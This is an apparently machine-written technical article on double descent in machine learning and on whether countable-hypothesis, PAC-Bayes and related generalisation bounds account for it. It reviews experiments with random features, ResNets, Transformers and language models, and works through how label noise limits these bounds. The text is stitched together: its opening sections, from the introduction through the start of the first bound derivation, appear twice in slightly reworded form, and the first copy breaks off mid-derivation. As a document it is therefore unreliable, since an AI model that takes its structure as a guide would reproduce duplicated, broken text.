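# Whether double descent is consistent with compression-based and PAC-Bayes accounts of generalisation

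## Double descent and the bounds meant to explain generalisation

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error depends on its size. As the model grows, its error on new data first falls, then climbs to a peak near the size where it can just fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The second fall surprised many researchers, because statistics textbooks had long taught that a model with a perfect fit has learned the noise along with the signal.

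Generalisation bounds are mathematical guarantees that limit how badly a trained model can do on new data. Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds (the name joins "probably approximately correct" learning to Bayesian statistics) base this guarantee on simplicity, so that a model that fits its training data and has a short description should also do well on new data. Researchers disagree about how much these ideas explain. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes and simpler related bounds have described double descent all along. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, examine several related frameworks, including universal coding, and find that none directly explains double descent in full generality.

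### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

In supervised learning, a training algorithm takes n labelled examples and picks a model from a class, such as all the weight settings of a given neural network. Training error is the model's error on those n examples. Test error is its error on new data from the same source, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

In *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, Lafon and Thomas (2024) explain the classical reasoning by splitting avoidable error into two parts. Approximation error is the avoidable error that even the best model in a class makes, and it shrinks as the class gets richer. Estimation error arises because the algorithm has to choose a model using limited data. It is at most twice the largest generalisation gap in the class, and that gap grows as the class gets richer. The sum of the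 falling and rising terms is usually U-shaped, so small models underfit, large ones overfit, and practitioners look for the model size that minimises the total.

The U-curve does not settle what happens once a model is large enough to reach zero or nearly zero training error. That size is called the interpolation threshold. A model that fits every training label, including wrong ones, is called an interpolating model. Beyond the threshold, many weight settings fit the data equally well, so training error can no longer be used to choose between them.

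### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and measured it in three kinds of model. The clearest case uses random Fourier features. This model is in effect a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen, so training reduces to linear regression on N features. On 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve, then rose sharply to a peak at N = 10,000, where there was one feature per example and the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, ending below the bottom of the U. The limiting model with infinitely many features, a kernel machine, had lower test error than every finite one.

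When N exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues always took the least-norm solution, the one with the shortest coefficient vector. They attribute the second descent to this choice, because a larger pool of features contains smoother functions that still pass through every data point. In a one-dimensional illustration, they fitted ten points with 40 random features and again with 4,000. The first fit was jagged and the second looked smooth, and the rescaled coefficient norm fell from about 695 to about 159.

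Their second case was a network with one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and output, which corresponds to roughly 50 hidden units. Small networks are hard to train to their best fit, so below the threshold they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one. Without this step the results were noisier, but the double descent was still visible. The third case was random forests, which average many decision trees. They first raised the number of leaves per tree until the trees interpolated and then raised the number of trees, so the horizontal axis shows leaves per tree up to that point and the number of trees after it.

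Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in the networks practitioners were using at the time. They varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network and of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, which ranged from very narrow up to the usual 64 channels in the first block. For text, they varied the embedding width of translation Transformers. The image data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In some runs they added label noise, giving each training label a set probability of being permanently replaced by a random wrong one. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, far longer than most people would train them.

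| Setting in Nakkiran and colleagues | Added label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | no (a plateau) | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| Transformers, translation | 0% | yes | no |

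The last column covers double descent over training time, with the model held fixed. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 falls early in training, rises around the time training error approaches zero, and falls again if training continues. A medium-sized network that barely reaches zero training error has a U-shaped test error curve, so early stopping is the right policy for it. Networks too small to fit the data keep improving as they train.

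Double descent also occurs as the training set grows. More examples are harder to fit, so the threshold and the peak move towards larger models, and a model that was beyond the peak can end up at it. For some Transformer sizes in the German-to-English task, 18,000 training samples gave a worse test loss than 4,000. The effect was milder on CIFAR-10, where, over a range of model widths, quadrupling the data brought no improvement. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) covers the same effect in linear regression, with the number of features held fixed while the number of examples grows. Nakkiran and colleagues unify all these versions using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit to near-zero error.

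They explain the peak informally. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its overall shape. Far beyond the threshold, many models do, and gradient descent finds one that accommodates the wrong labels while still doing well elsewhere.

Wilson traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, with further reports in 1990, 1991 and 1993. Belkin and colleagues suggest that it stayed obscure because classical statistics used small, fixed sets of features, richer methods nearly always came with regularisation, and the peak is easy to miss because it spans a narrow range of model sizes.

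### When the peak appears

Label noise makes the peak taller and moves it towards larger models. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms both effects and adds that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. Cheng and Spiegel repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026 with a five-layer network and found the peak at 20% label noise and with completely random labels. Random labels leave nothing to learn, and guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a test loss of 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The networks trained on random labels averaged 8.66 nats near the threshold because they were confident in wrong predictions.

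Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that noise itself causes the peak. Suppose the wrong labels came from a deterministic rule too complex for the network to learn. An ideal classifier could undo the rule and lose no accuracy, but the network's test-error curve would look the same. On this view, label noise is a proxy for any mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, which would also explain the peak on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

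Regularisation, a general name for anything that discourages extreme fits, works against double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 work, describes the effect as occurring in models trained without early stopping or regularisation, but there are exceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues report one setting, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where a peak survives even optimal early stopping. They also list runs with 20% label noise that still showed a peak despite weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

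Practitioners nearly always regularise, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent mostly doesn't matter outside the laboratory. They point out that the main studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally show no double descent, which they attribute to regularisation, both deliberate and built into ordinary training. They also doubt that parameter count is a good measure of complexity in non-linear models. They would still keep double descent as a test case for broad theories.

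The absence of double descent in language models in their usual regime is easy to understand, because these models never get near their interpolation threshold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A common rule for efficient training uses 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, which leaves less than 0.2 bits of storage per token. A token of ordinary text carries several bits of information even for a well-trained model.

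Some of the old behaviour returns when data is scarce. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. Each string carries 704 bits, so by their estimate a model with a million parameters can store about 5,000 strings. Test loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the set exceeded it. They report double descent at the corresponding point on web text too. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on a fixed 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they retuned the training settings for each size, with weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, loss fell steadily with size. They connect this with regression theory, in which optimal regularisation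 removes the double descent peak. However, their untuned curve shows only the rise in loss, and they did not train models large enough to look for a second fall.

Repeating training data matters in a similar way. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that small language models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens reach their lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then get worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeating even a small fraction of the training data can make test loss non-monotonic. So the claim that language models don't show double descent applies to models trained the way companies have usually trained them, on more text than they can memorise.

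The second descent also does not always reach a lower test loss than the first. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Test loss peaked and fell again as the models grew, but it levelled off above its first minimum because the largest models were converging on a function that reproduces the training images. With early stopping (in the image experiments) or a ridge penalty (in the theory), the peak and the plateau both disappeared, and large models performed best. Any account of the second descent therefore has to allow for cases where a larger model that fits the data perfectly generalises worse than a smaller one.

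### A bound from a list of models

The simplest compression-based bound takes only a few lines to derive. The derivation starts with one model h, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training error R̂(h) is an average over n independent examples and estimates its test error R(h).

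## Double descent and the bounds meant to explain generalisation

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error on new data changes with the model's size. As the model grows, the error first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The second fall surprised many researchers because statistics textbooks had long taught that a model that fits its training data perfectly has learned the noise along with the signal.

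Generalisation bounds are mathematical guarantees that limit how badly a trained model can do on new data. Under compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds (the name joins "probably approximately correct" learning to Bayesian statistics), a model that fits its training data and has a short description should also do well on new data. Researchers disagree about how well these ideas explain double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes and simpler related frameworks have described it all along. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, review several related frameworks, including universal coding, and find none that directly explains double descent in full generality.

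### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives n examples, each an input with a label, and picks a model from some class, such as all the weight settings of a given neural network. Training error is the model's error on those examples. Test error is its error on new data from the same source, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

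Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, explain the classical reasoning through two kinds of error. Approximation error is the avoidable error that even the best model in a class makes, and it shrinks as the class gets richer. Estimation error arises because the algorithm has to choose a model using limited data. It is at most twice the largest generalisation gap in the class, and that gap grows as the class gets richer. Adding the falling term to the rising one usually gives a U-shaped curve, where small models underfit, large ones overfit, and practitioners look for the lowest point.

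The U-curve leaves open what happens once a model is large enough to reach zero or near-zero training error. That size is called the interpolation threshold, and a model that fits every training label, including wrong ones, is called an interpolating model. Beyond the threshold, many different weight settings fit the training data equally well, so training error no longer distinguishes between them.

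### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and measured it in three kinds of model. The cleanest case uses random Fourier features. This model is in effect a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training reduces to linear regression on N features. On 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, test error traced the familiar U as N increased, then rose sharply to a peak at N = 10,000, one feature per example, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. The limiting model with infinitely many features, a kernel machine, beat every finite one.

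When N exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues always chose the least-norm solution, the one with the shortest coefficient vector. They attribute the second descent to this choice. A larger pool of features allows smoother functions that still pass through every data point. In a one-dimensional example, they fitted ten points using random features. The fit with 40 features was jagged and had a rescaled coefficient norm of about 695, while the fit with 4,000 looked smooth and had a rescaled norm of about 159.

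Their second case was a network with one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and output, or roughly 50 hidden units. Small networks are hard to train to their best fit, so below the threshold they started each network from the weights of a smaller one. Without this, the results were noisier, but the double descent was still visible. The third case was random forests, which average many decision trees. They first raised the number of leaves per tree until the trees interpolated, then raised the number of trees, so the horizontal axis shows leaves per tree in the first part and the number of trees in the second.

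Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in the networks practitioners were using at the time. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, from very narrow up to the usual 64 channels in the first block. They also varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network and, for text, the embedding width of translation Transformers. The image data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In some runs they added label noise by giving each training label a set probability of being permanently replaced with a random wrong one. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, far more than most people would.

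| Setting in Nakkiran and colleagues | Added label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | no (a plateau) | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| Transformers, translation | 0% | yes | no |

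The last column covers double descent in a single model over the course of training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 falls early, rises around the time training error approaches zero, and falls again if training continues. For a medium-sized network that barely reaches zero training error, test error follows a U-shaped curve over time, so early stopping works best. For networks too small to fit the data, test error keeps falling.

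Double descent can also occur as the training set grows. More examples are harder to fit, so the threshold and the peak both move towards larger models, and a model that was well beyond the peak can end up right on it. For some Transformer sizes in the German-to-English task, training on 18,000 samples gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000. The effect was milder on CIFAR-10, where quadrupling the data brought no improvement for models in a range of widths. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) covers the same effect in linear regression, where the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples grows. Nakkiran and colleagues describe all these versions in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit to near-zero error.

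They explain the peak informally. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins its overall shape. Far beyond the threshold, many models fit, and gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels but still predicts well on other inputs.

Wilson traces double descent to 1989 work by Manfred Opper and colleagues, with further reports in 1990, 1991 and 1993. Belkin and colleagues suggest that it stayed obscure because classical statistics used small, fixed sets of features, richer methods were nearly always regularised, and the peak spans a narrow range of model sizes and is easy to miss.

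### When the peak appears

Label noise makes the peak taller and moves it towards larger models. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms both effects and adds that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. Cheng and Spiegel repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026 with a five-layer network and found the peak both with 20% label noise and with completely random labels. When the labels are random there is nothing to learn, and guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a test loss of 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Their networks averaged 8.66 nats near the threshold, so they were making wrong predictions with high confidence.

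Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the peak comes from a mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, and that label noise is only a proxy for this mismatch. If the wrong labels came from a deterministic rule too complex for the network to learn, the network's curve would look the same, even though an ideal classifier could undo the rule and lose no accuracy. Mismatch would also explain the peak on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

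Regularisation, a general name for anything that discourages extreme fits, tends to reduce the double-descent peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 work, says the effect occurs in models trained without early stopping or regularisation, but Nakkiran and colleagues report some exceptions. In one setting, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, a peak remains even with optimal early stopping. They also report a peak in runs with 20% label noise despite the use of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

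In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent mostly doesn't matter outside the laboratory, where practitioners nearly always regularise. They point out that the main studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally show no double descent, and suggest that regularisation, both deliberate and built into ordinary training, may be the reason. They also doubt that parameter count is a good measure of complexity in non-linear models. They would still keep double descent as a test case for broad theories.

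The absence of double descent in language models trained in their usual regime is easy to understand. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A common rule for efficient training uses 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, which leaves less than 0.2 bits of storage per token. A token of ordinary text carries several bits of information even for a well-trained model, so a model trained by this rule never gets near its interpolation threshold.

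Some of the old behaviour returns when data is scarce. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. Each string carries 704 bits, so by their estimate a model with a million parameters can store about 5,000 of them. Test loss got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the set exceeded it. They also report double descent at the corresponding point on web text.

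Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of increasing size on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they retuned the training settings for each size, with weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, loss fell steadily with size. They connect this with regression theory, in which the best choice of regularisation removes the double-descent peak. However, their untuned curve does not show a second fall after the rise within the sizes they trained.

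Repeating training data matters in a similar way. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that small language models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens reach their lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then get worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Hernandez and colleagues that test loss can become non-monotonic when a small fraction of the training data repeats. So the claim that language models don't show double descent applies to the way companies have usually trained them, on more text than they can memorise.

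The second descent can also end at a higher test loss than the first. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) reports this in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Test loss peaked and fell again as the models grew, but it levelled off above its first minimum because the largest models were converging on a function that reproduces the training images. With early stopping (in the image experiments) or a ridge penalty on the weights (in the theory), the peak and the plateau both disappeared, and large models performed best. Any account of the second descent therefore has to allow for cases where a larger model that fits the training data perfectly generalises worse than a smaller one.

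### A bound from a list of models

The derivation of the simplest compression bound starts with one model h, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training error R̂(h) is an average over n independent examples, its test error is R(h), and both errors are between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²).

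A trained model does not meet that condition, since the algorithm picked it precisely because its training error came out low. The guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. To arrange this, give each model a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share δP(h) of some total failure probability δ. Set exp(−2nε²) equal to that share, solve for ε, and add up the shares. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

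R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

Wilson calls this the countable-hypothesis bound because the list of models can be infinite, provided its members can be numbered. The distribution P is the prior. It must be chosen before seeing the data, but it need not reflect anyone's beliefs, and the training algorithm need not use it. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

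The term log 1/P(h) is a code length. Suppose we fix a binary codeword for every model in advance, with no codeword the beginning of another. If the codeword for h has L(h) bits, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as a prior. Conversely, any prior yields a code in which h takes log₂ 1/P(h) bits, rounded up. For example, three models with prior probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter could have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. Choosing a prior is therefore equivalent to choosing a code, and a model's description length is the number of bits in its codeword.

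If a model makes no errors on 50,000 training images, the number in CIFAR-10, and can be described in 1,000 bits, its test error is at most 8.3%, with a 5% probability that the bound fails. At 10,000 bits the limit is 26%, and at about 117,000 bits it reaches 90%, the error of guessing among ten classes. A bound no better than guessing is vacuous. The five-layer network of Nakkiran and colleagues at width 64 has 1,558,026 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take about 50 million bits to write out, which gives a bound of roughly 1,860%. A non-vacuous bound for that network would require a code that uses less than one bit for every thirteen parameters.

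### From one model to a distribution of models

PAC-Bayes bounds save bits by not insisting on one exact model. After seeing the data, one chooses a posterior Q, a distribution over models that fit well, and asks about the average test error of models drawn from it. In place of log 1/P(h) comes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of log( Q(h) / P(h) )

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe models drawn from the posterior Q with a code built for the prior instead of one built for Q. If 1,024 models have equal prior weight, naming one takes 10 bits. If 256 of them fit the data equally well and Q is uniform over those, the divergence is only 2 bits. The sender still transmits 10 bits, but 8 of them only pick among interchangeable models and, as Wilson explains, could carry another message.

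With this replacement the bound takes the form that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. In one common version, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every posterior Q simultaneously,

average R(h) under Q ≤ average R̂(h) under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

The small logarithmic term differs between versions. If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence reduces to log 1/P(h), and the bound reduces to the earlier one apart from that term. For networks with real-valued weights, Q has to be spread out, because specifying an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. A common choice is to make both distributions Gaussians of the same width σ, with P centred on a starting point w₀ and Q on the trained weights w. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ², which is half the squared distance that training moved the weights, measured in units of σ. In this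 sense, a model is simple if its weights stay close to the centre of the prior.

In theory, the best code length for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it in some fixed programming language. No computable code beats this by more than a constant that does not depend on the object. Wilson builds a prior from it by giving each model the weight 2^(−K), where K is the model's Kolmogorov complexity given the architecture. Morris and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute K in general. But an upper bound needs only an overestimate of K, which any compressed file provides. If a model compresses to C bits, K is at most about C + 2 log₂ C, and this value can replace K in the bound.

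### Measures of the whole model class

Older theory takes a different route to the same kind of guarantee, and its measures of complexity belong to the class of models as a whole. The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d features it is at most d + 1. Lafon and Thomas give the corresponding inequality: the expected value of the largest gap between training and test error, over all models in a class of VC dimension V, is at most

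4 √[ V log(n + 1) / n ]

With 10,000 examples, this bound is below 1 only if V is 67 or less. At V = 10,000, roughly the value for a linear classifier on 10,000 features, the bound is about 12, although the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the actual inputs. One assigns +1 or −1 to each training point by coin flip, finds the model in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averages the agreement over many rounds. A class that can fit any labelling of its training points has the maximum complexity, and large neural networks do fit random labels. The bound is then vacuous regardless of which model training chose or how well that model does. Cheng and Spiegel describe both measures as notoriously loose for such networks.

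Besides being loose, these two measures cannot locate the peak, because neither depends on the true labels or the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that adding label noise moves the peak, and training for longer also takes a network through one. In the countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds, by contrast, the penalty depends on the particular model or distribution that training produced, so a large class adds nothing to the penalty if the chosen model has a short codeword.

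### Why counting parameters makes the second descent look impossible

Belkin and colleagues identify the capacity of a function class with the number of parameters needed to specify a function in it, and many discussions of overfitting implicitly do the same. Under a bound that makes this assumption, the second descent is puzzling. If each of W weights takes a fixed number of bits, the bound's complexity penalty grows with the square root of W. Below the interpolation threshold, a larger model can offset this with lower training error. Above the threshold, training error is already zero, so adding weights only raises the bound. In this range, doubling the width of a convolutional network roughly quadruples its number of weights and so doubles the penalty, while its test error falls.

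A bound that rises while test error falls is still valid, but it doesn't explain the fall. However, a code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight is only one of many possible codes, and the number of weights appears in neither log 1/P(h) nor KL(Q‖P). Other properties of a fitted model can shrink as parameters are added. In the random-feature experiments on MNIST, the norm of the coefficients peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error.

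## What a bound must do to account for the second descent

A generalisation bound can be consistent with double descent in three senses. It can be compatible with the curve, as every valid bound is, because test error can move anywhere below an upper limit. It can track the curve, rising and falling at roughly the same model sizes as test error. Or it can explain the curve. To do that, its value must be well below the error of guessing and not too far above the real error, and its complexity term must fall for a reason fixed in advance, such as a prior chosen before anyone saw the data.

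Wilson writes that double descent is consistent with PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, that these bounds formally characterise it, and that they can be used to track it. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

### A bound that does not depend on the model

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, derive a bound that is compatible with double descent but neither tracks nor explains it. A computer can only store finite strings of bits, so the possible training examples can be numbered. Suzuki and Wang consider deterministic training algorithms that ignore the order of the data, so the trained model depends only on how many times each possible example occurs in the training set. A description of those counts therefore also describes the model, and the countable-hypothesis bound applies with a prior over counts instead of weights.

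The cost of describing the counts depends on how widely the data distribution spreads its probability. Suzuki and Wang measure this with the Rényi entropy H_α, a family of entropies that includes the usual Shannon entropy at α = 1. Roughly speaking, exp(H_α) is the effective number of distinct examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the generalisation gap is at most

√[ (exp(H_α) / n)^(1−α) ]

for the best choice of α between 0 and 1. The gap has to be small once the training set is much larger than the effective number of distinct examples.

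This formula does not depend on the network, so the bound is the same at every width. Suzuki and Wang write that their framework cannot explain double descent, because the size of the effect depends on details such as the number of training epochs, but that the framework is "not inconsistent with related experimental results". The bound is also too loose to be useful for image data. If practically no photograph occurs twice, the best α is 1, and with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence the full formula gives a bound of about 440% on a gap that cannot exceed 100%.

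The bound can depend on label noise. Uniformly random labels add the logarithm of the number of classes to the entropy, and Suzuki and Wang offer this as the reason networks trained on random labels have such large generalisation gaps. But at α = 1 the entropy drops out of the formula, so this explanation doesn't work for photographs that never repeat.

### A bound that tracks the curve by measuring it

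A bound can also follow test error closely without explaining it. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens when the prior depends on the data. One trains a network on part of the training set, centres the prior on the result, and computes the bound from the remaining examples. The theorem still holds because the prior does not depend on those examples. On CIFAR-10, using 80% of the training images for the prior gave a bound of 16.6%, compared with 58.2% for a prior fixed in advance. But the best result came from doing no further training after the first stage, which made the KL divergence practically zero. The bound then consisted of the network's error on 10,000 images it had not trained on, plus a margin of one or two percentage points.

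Computing a bound with a data-dependent prior at every width would reproduce the double-descent curve almost exactly, because it would amount to measuring test error at every width. It would not explain why the error falls a second time. Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds with data-independent priors are the informative ones for understanding generalisation. Wilson cites the 16.6% figure to show how tight generalisation bounds can be, but it comes from a data-dependent prior and so does little to explain why the network generalises.

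### Beyond the threshold, only the complexity term can fall

Training error is near zero at every width beyond the interpolation threshold, so test error almost equals the generalisation gap. A bound can therefore fall only if its complexity term falls.

The square-root bound is needlessly loose for models with zero training error. A better version, leaving out the small logarithmic term, is

average test error ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(Q‖P) / n)

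with the divergence in nats. The idea behind it is simple. A model with test error R has a chance of (1 − R)^n of fitting n examples by luck. A code length of K nats allows about exp(K) candidate models, so a lucky fit becomes likely only once exp(K) × (1 − R)^n reaches about 1. Solving for R gives 1 − exp(−K/n).

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, prove a version of this for average code lengths and note that it is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. They also show that code length alone cannot give a better guarantee. In their example, every true label is 0, and a badly designed learner searches through random functions that output 1 with probability α until it finds one that fits all n training examples. The code length of that function is about n log 1/(1 − α), and its test error is α, which equals the bound.

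With ten classes, a bound becomes vacuous when the KL divergence reaches 2.30 nats per training example. Guaranteeing a test error of at most 50% requires a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats per example, and guaranteeing at most 20% requires at most 0.22. So if test error falls from 50% to 20% as networks get wider, the KL divergence would have to shrink by about two thirds for the bound to match the curve, while the number of weights grows many times over.

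### What it costs to fit random labels

Label noise limits how far the divergence can shrink. For a fixed set of n training images, a model drawn from the prior assigns one label to each image, so the prior defines a probability distribution over labellings of the images. An interpolating posterior contains only models that reproduce the training labels y, so its KL divergence from the prior is at least log 1/P(y), where P(y) is the probability of y under this distribution. The divergence equals log 1/P(y) when the posterior is the prior restricted to interpolating models.

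Now suppose the labels are partly random. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the average of log 1/P(y) cannot be smaller than the entropy of the labels given the images, whichever distribution P one fixes in advance. Therefore

average KL(Q‖P) ≥ H(labels | images)

The network's width does not appear in this inequality. The prior can even differ between widths, as long as it never depends on the training labels.

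Lotfi and colleagues prove that when every label is random, a model that fits the labels is very unlikely to have a description much shorter than the labels themselves. The model provides a description of the labels, and by a counting argument, at most one labelling in 2^(c−1) has a description at least c bits shorter than the labels written out in full. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, all their error bounds were 100%.

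Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, observe that when a network fits the noise in partly random labels, the information its weights contain about the labels grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples. A bound on the generalisation gap that uses this information therefore levels off at a constant as n grows.

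The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give a concrete example. Suppose we replace 20% of the labels with labels drawn uniformly from all ten classes. One replacement in ten is right by chance, so 18% of the labels end up wrong, 2% for each of the nine wrong classes. If the image otherwise determines the label, the entropy is

H(0.18) + 0.18 ln 9 = 0.471 + 0.396 = 0.867 nats per label

or about 7.6 kilobytes for the whole training set. For comparison, the compressed network behind Lotfi and colleagues' best data-independent bound on clean CIFAR-10 takes 1.2 kilobytes.

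Putting 0.867 into the zero-training-error bound gives 1 − exp(−0.867), or 58%. The square-root version gives 66%. The 0.867 varies slightly with the random labels drawn, but one standard deviation moves the 58% by only about 0.3 percentage points. A classifier that always gave the clean label would have 18% error on test data with the same noise. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, replacement labels were always wrong, which raises the 58% to 61% and the 18% to 20%.

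The same calculation works for other amounts of noise. All the errors below are for test labels as noisy as the training labels.

| Labels replaced | Entropy per label (nats) | Lowest possible error | Error if the model repeats the noise | Lowest value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.500 | 9% | 17% | 39% |
| 20% | 0.867 | 18% | 32% | 58% |
| 50% | 1.677 | 45% | 68% | 81% |
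| 100% | 2.303 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With completely random labels, the bound's lowest value is 90%, which is also the error of every classifier, so the bound is not loose there. The discrepancy arises when the labels mix signal and noise. The last column also rises with the amount of noise, which fits Wilson's observation about a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model with, in effect, infinitely many parameters) and a ResNet. As each model fits CIFAR-10 with more altered labels, its marginal likelihood, which is closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, gets steadily worse along with test error. This is evidence that these bounds respond correctly to noise, but not evidence about how they respond to width.

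### How interpolating models actually do

The fourth column of the table describes a model that fits the noise in its training data and then makes similar random mistakes, at the same rate, on new data. Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest computer program that fits a noisy training set behaves this way. With two classes and each label wrong with probability L, the program's test error approaches 2L(1 − L), and the bound approaches 1 − 2^(−H(L)), where H is the entropy in bits. At 10% noise, these limits are 18% and 28%, and the best possible error is 10%.

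The program ends up there because of how it stores the wrong labels. It stores only the index of a pseudo-random function, found by search, that happens to be 1 on the mislabelled training examples and 0 on the others. On new data, that function flips labels at random. Storing a list of the mislabelled examples and following the clean rule everywhere else would give close to the best possible test error, but it would take more bits because the list has to identify individual examples.

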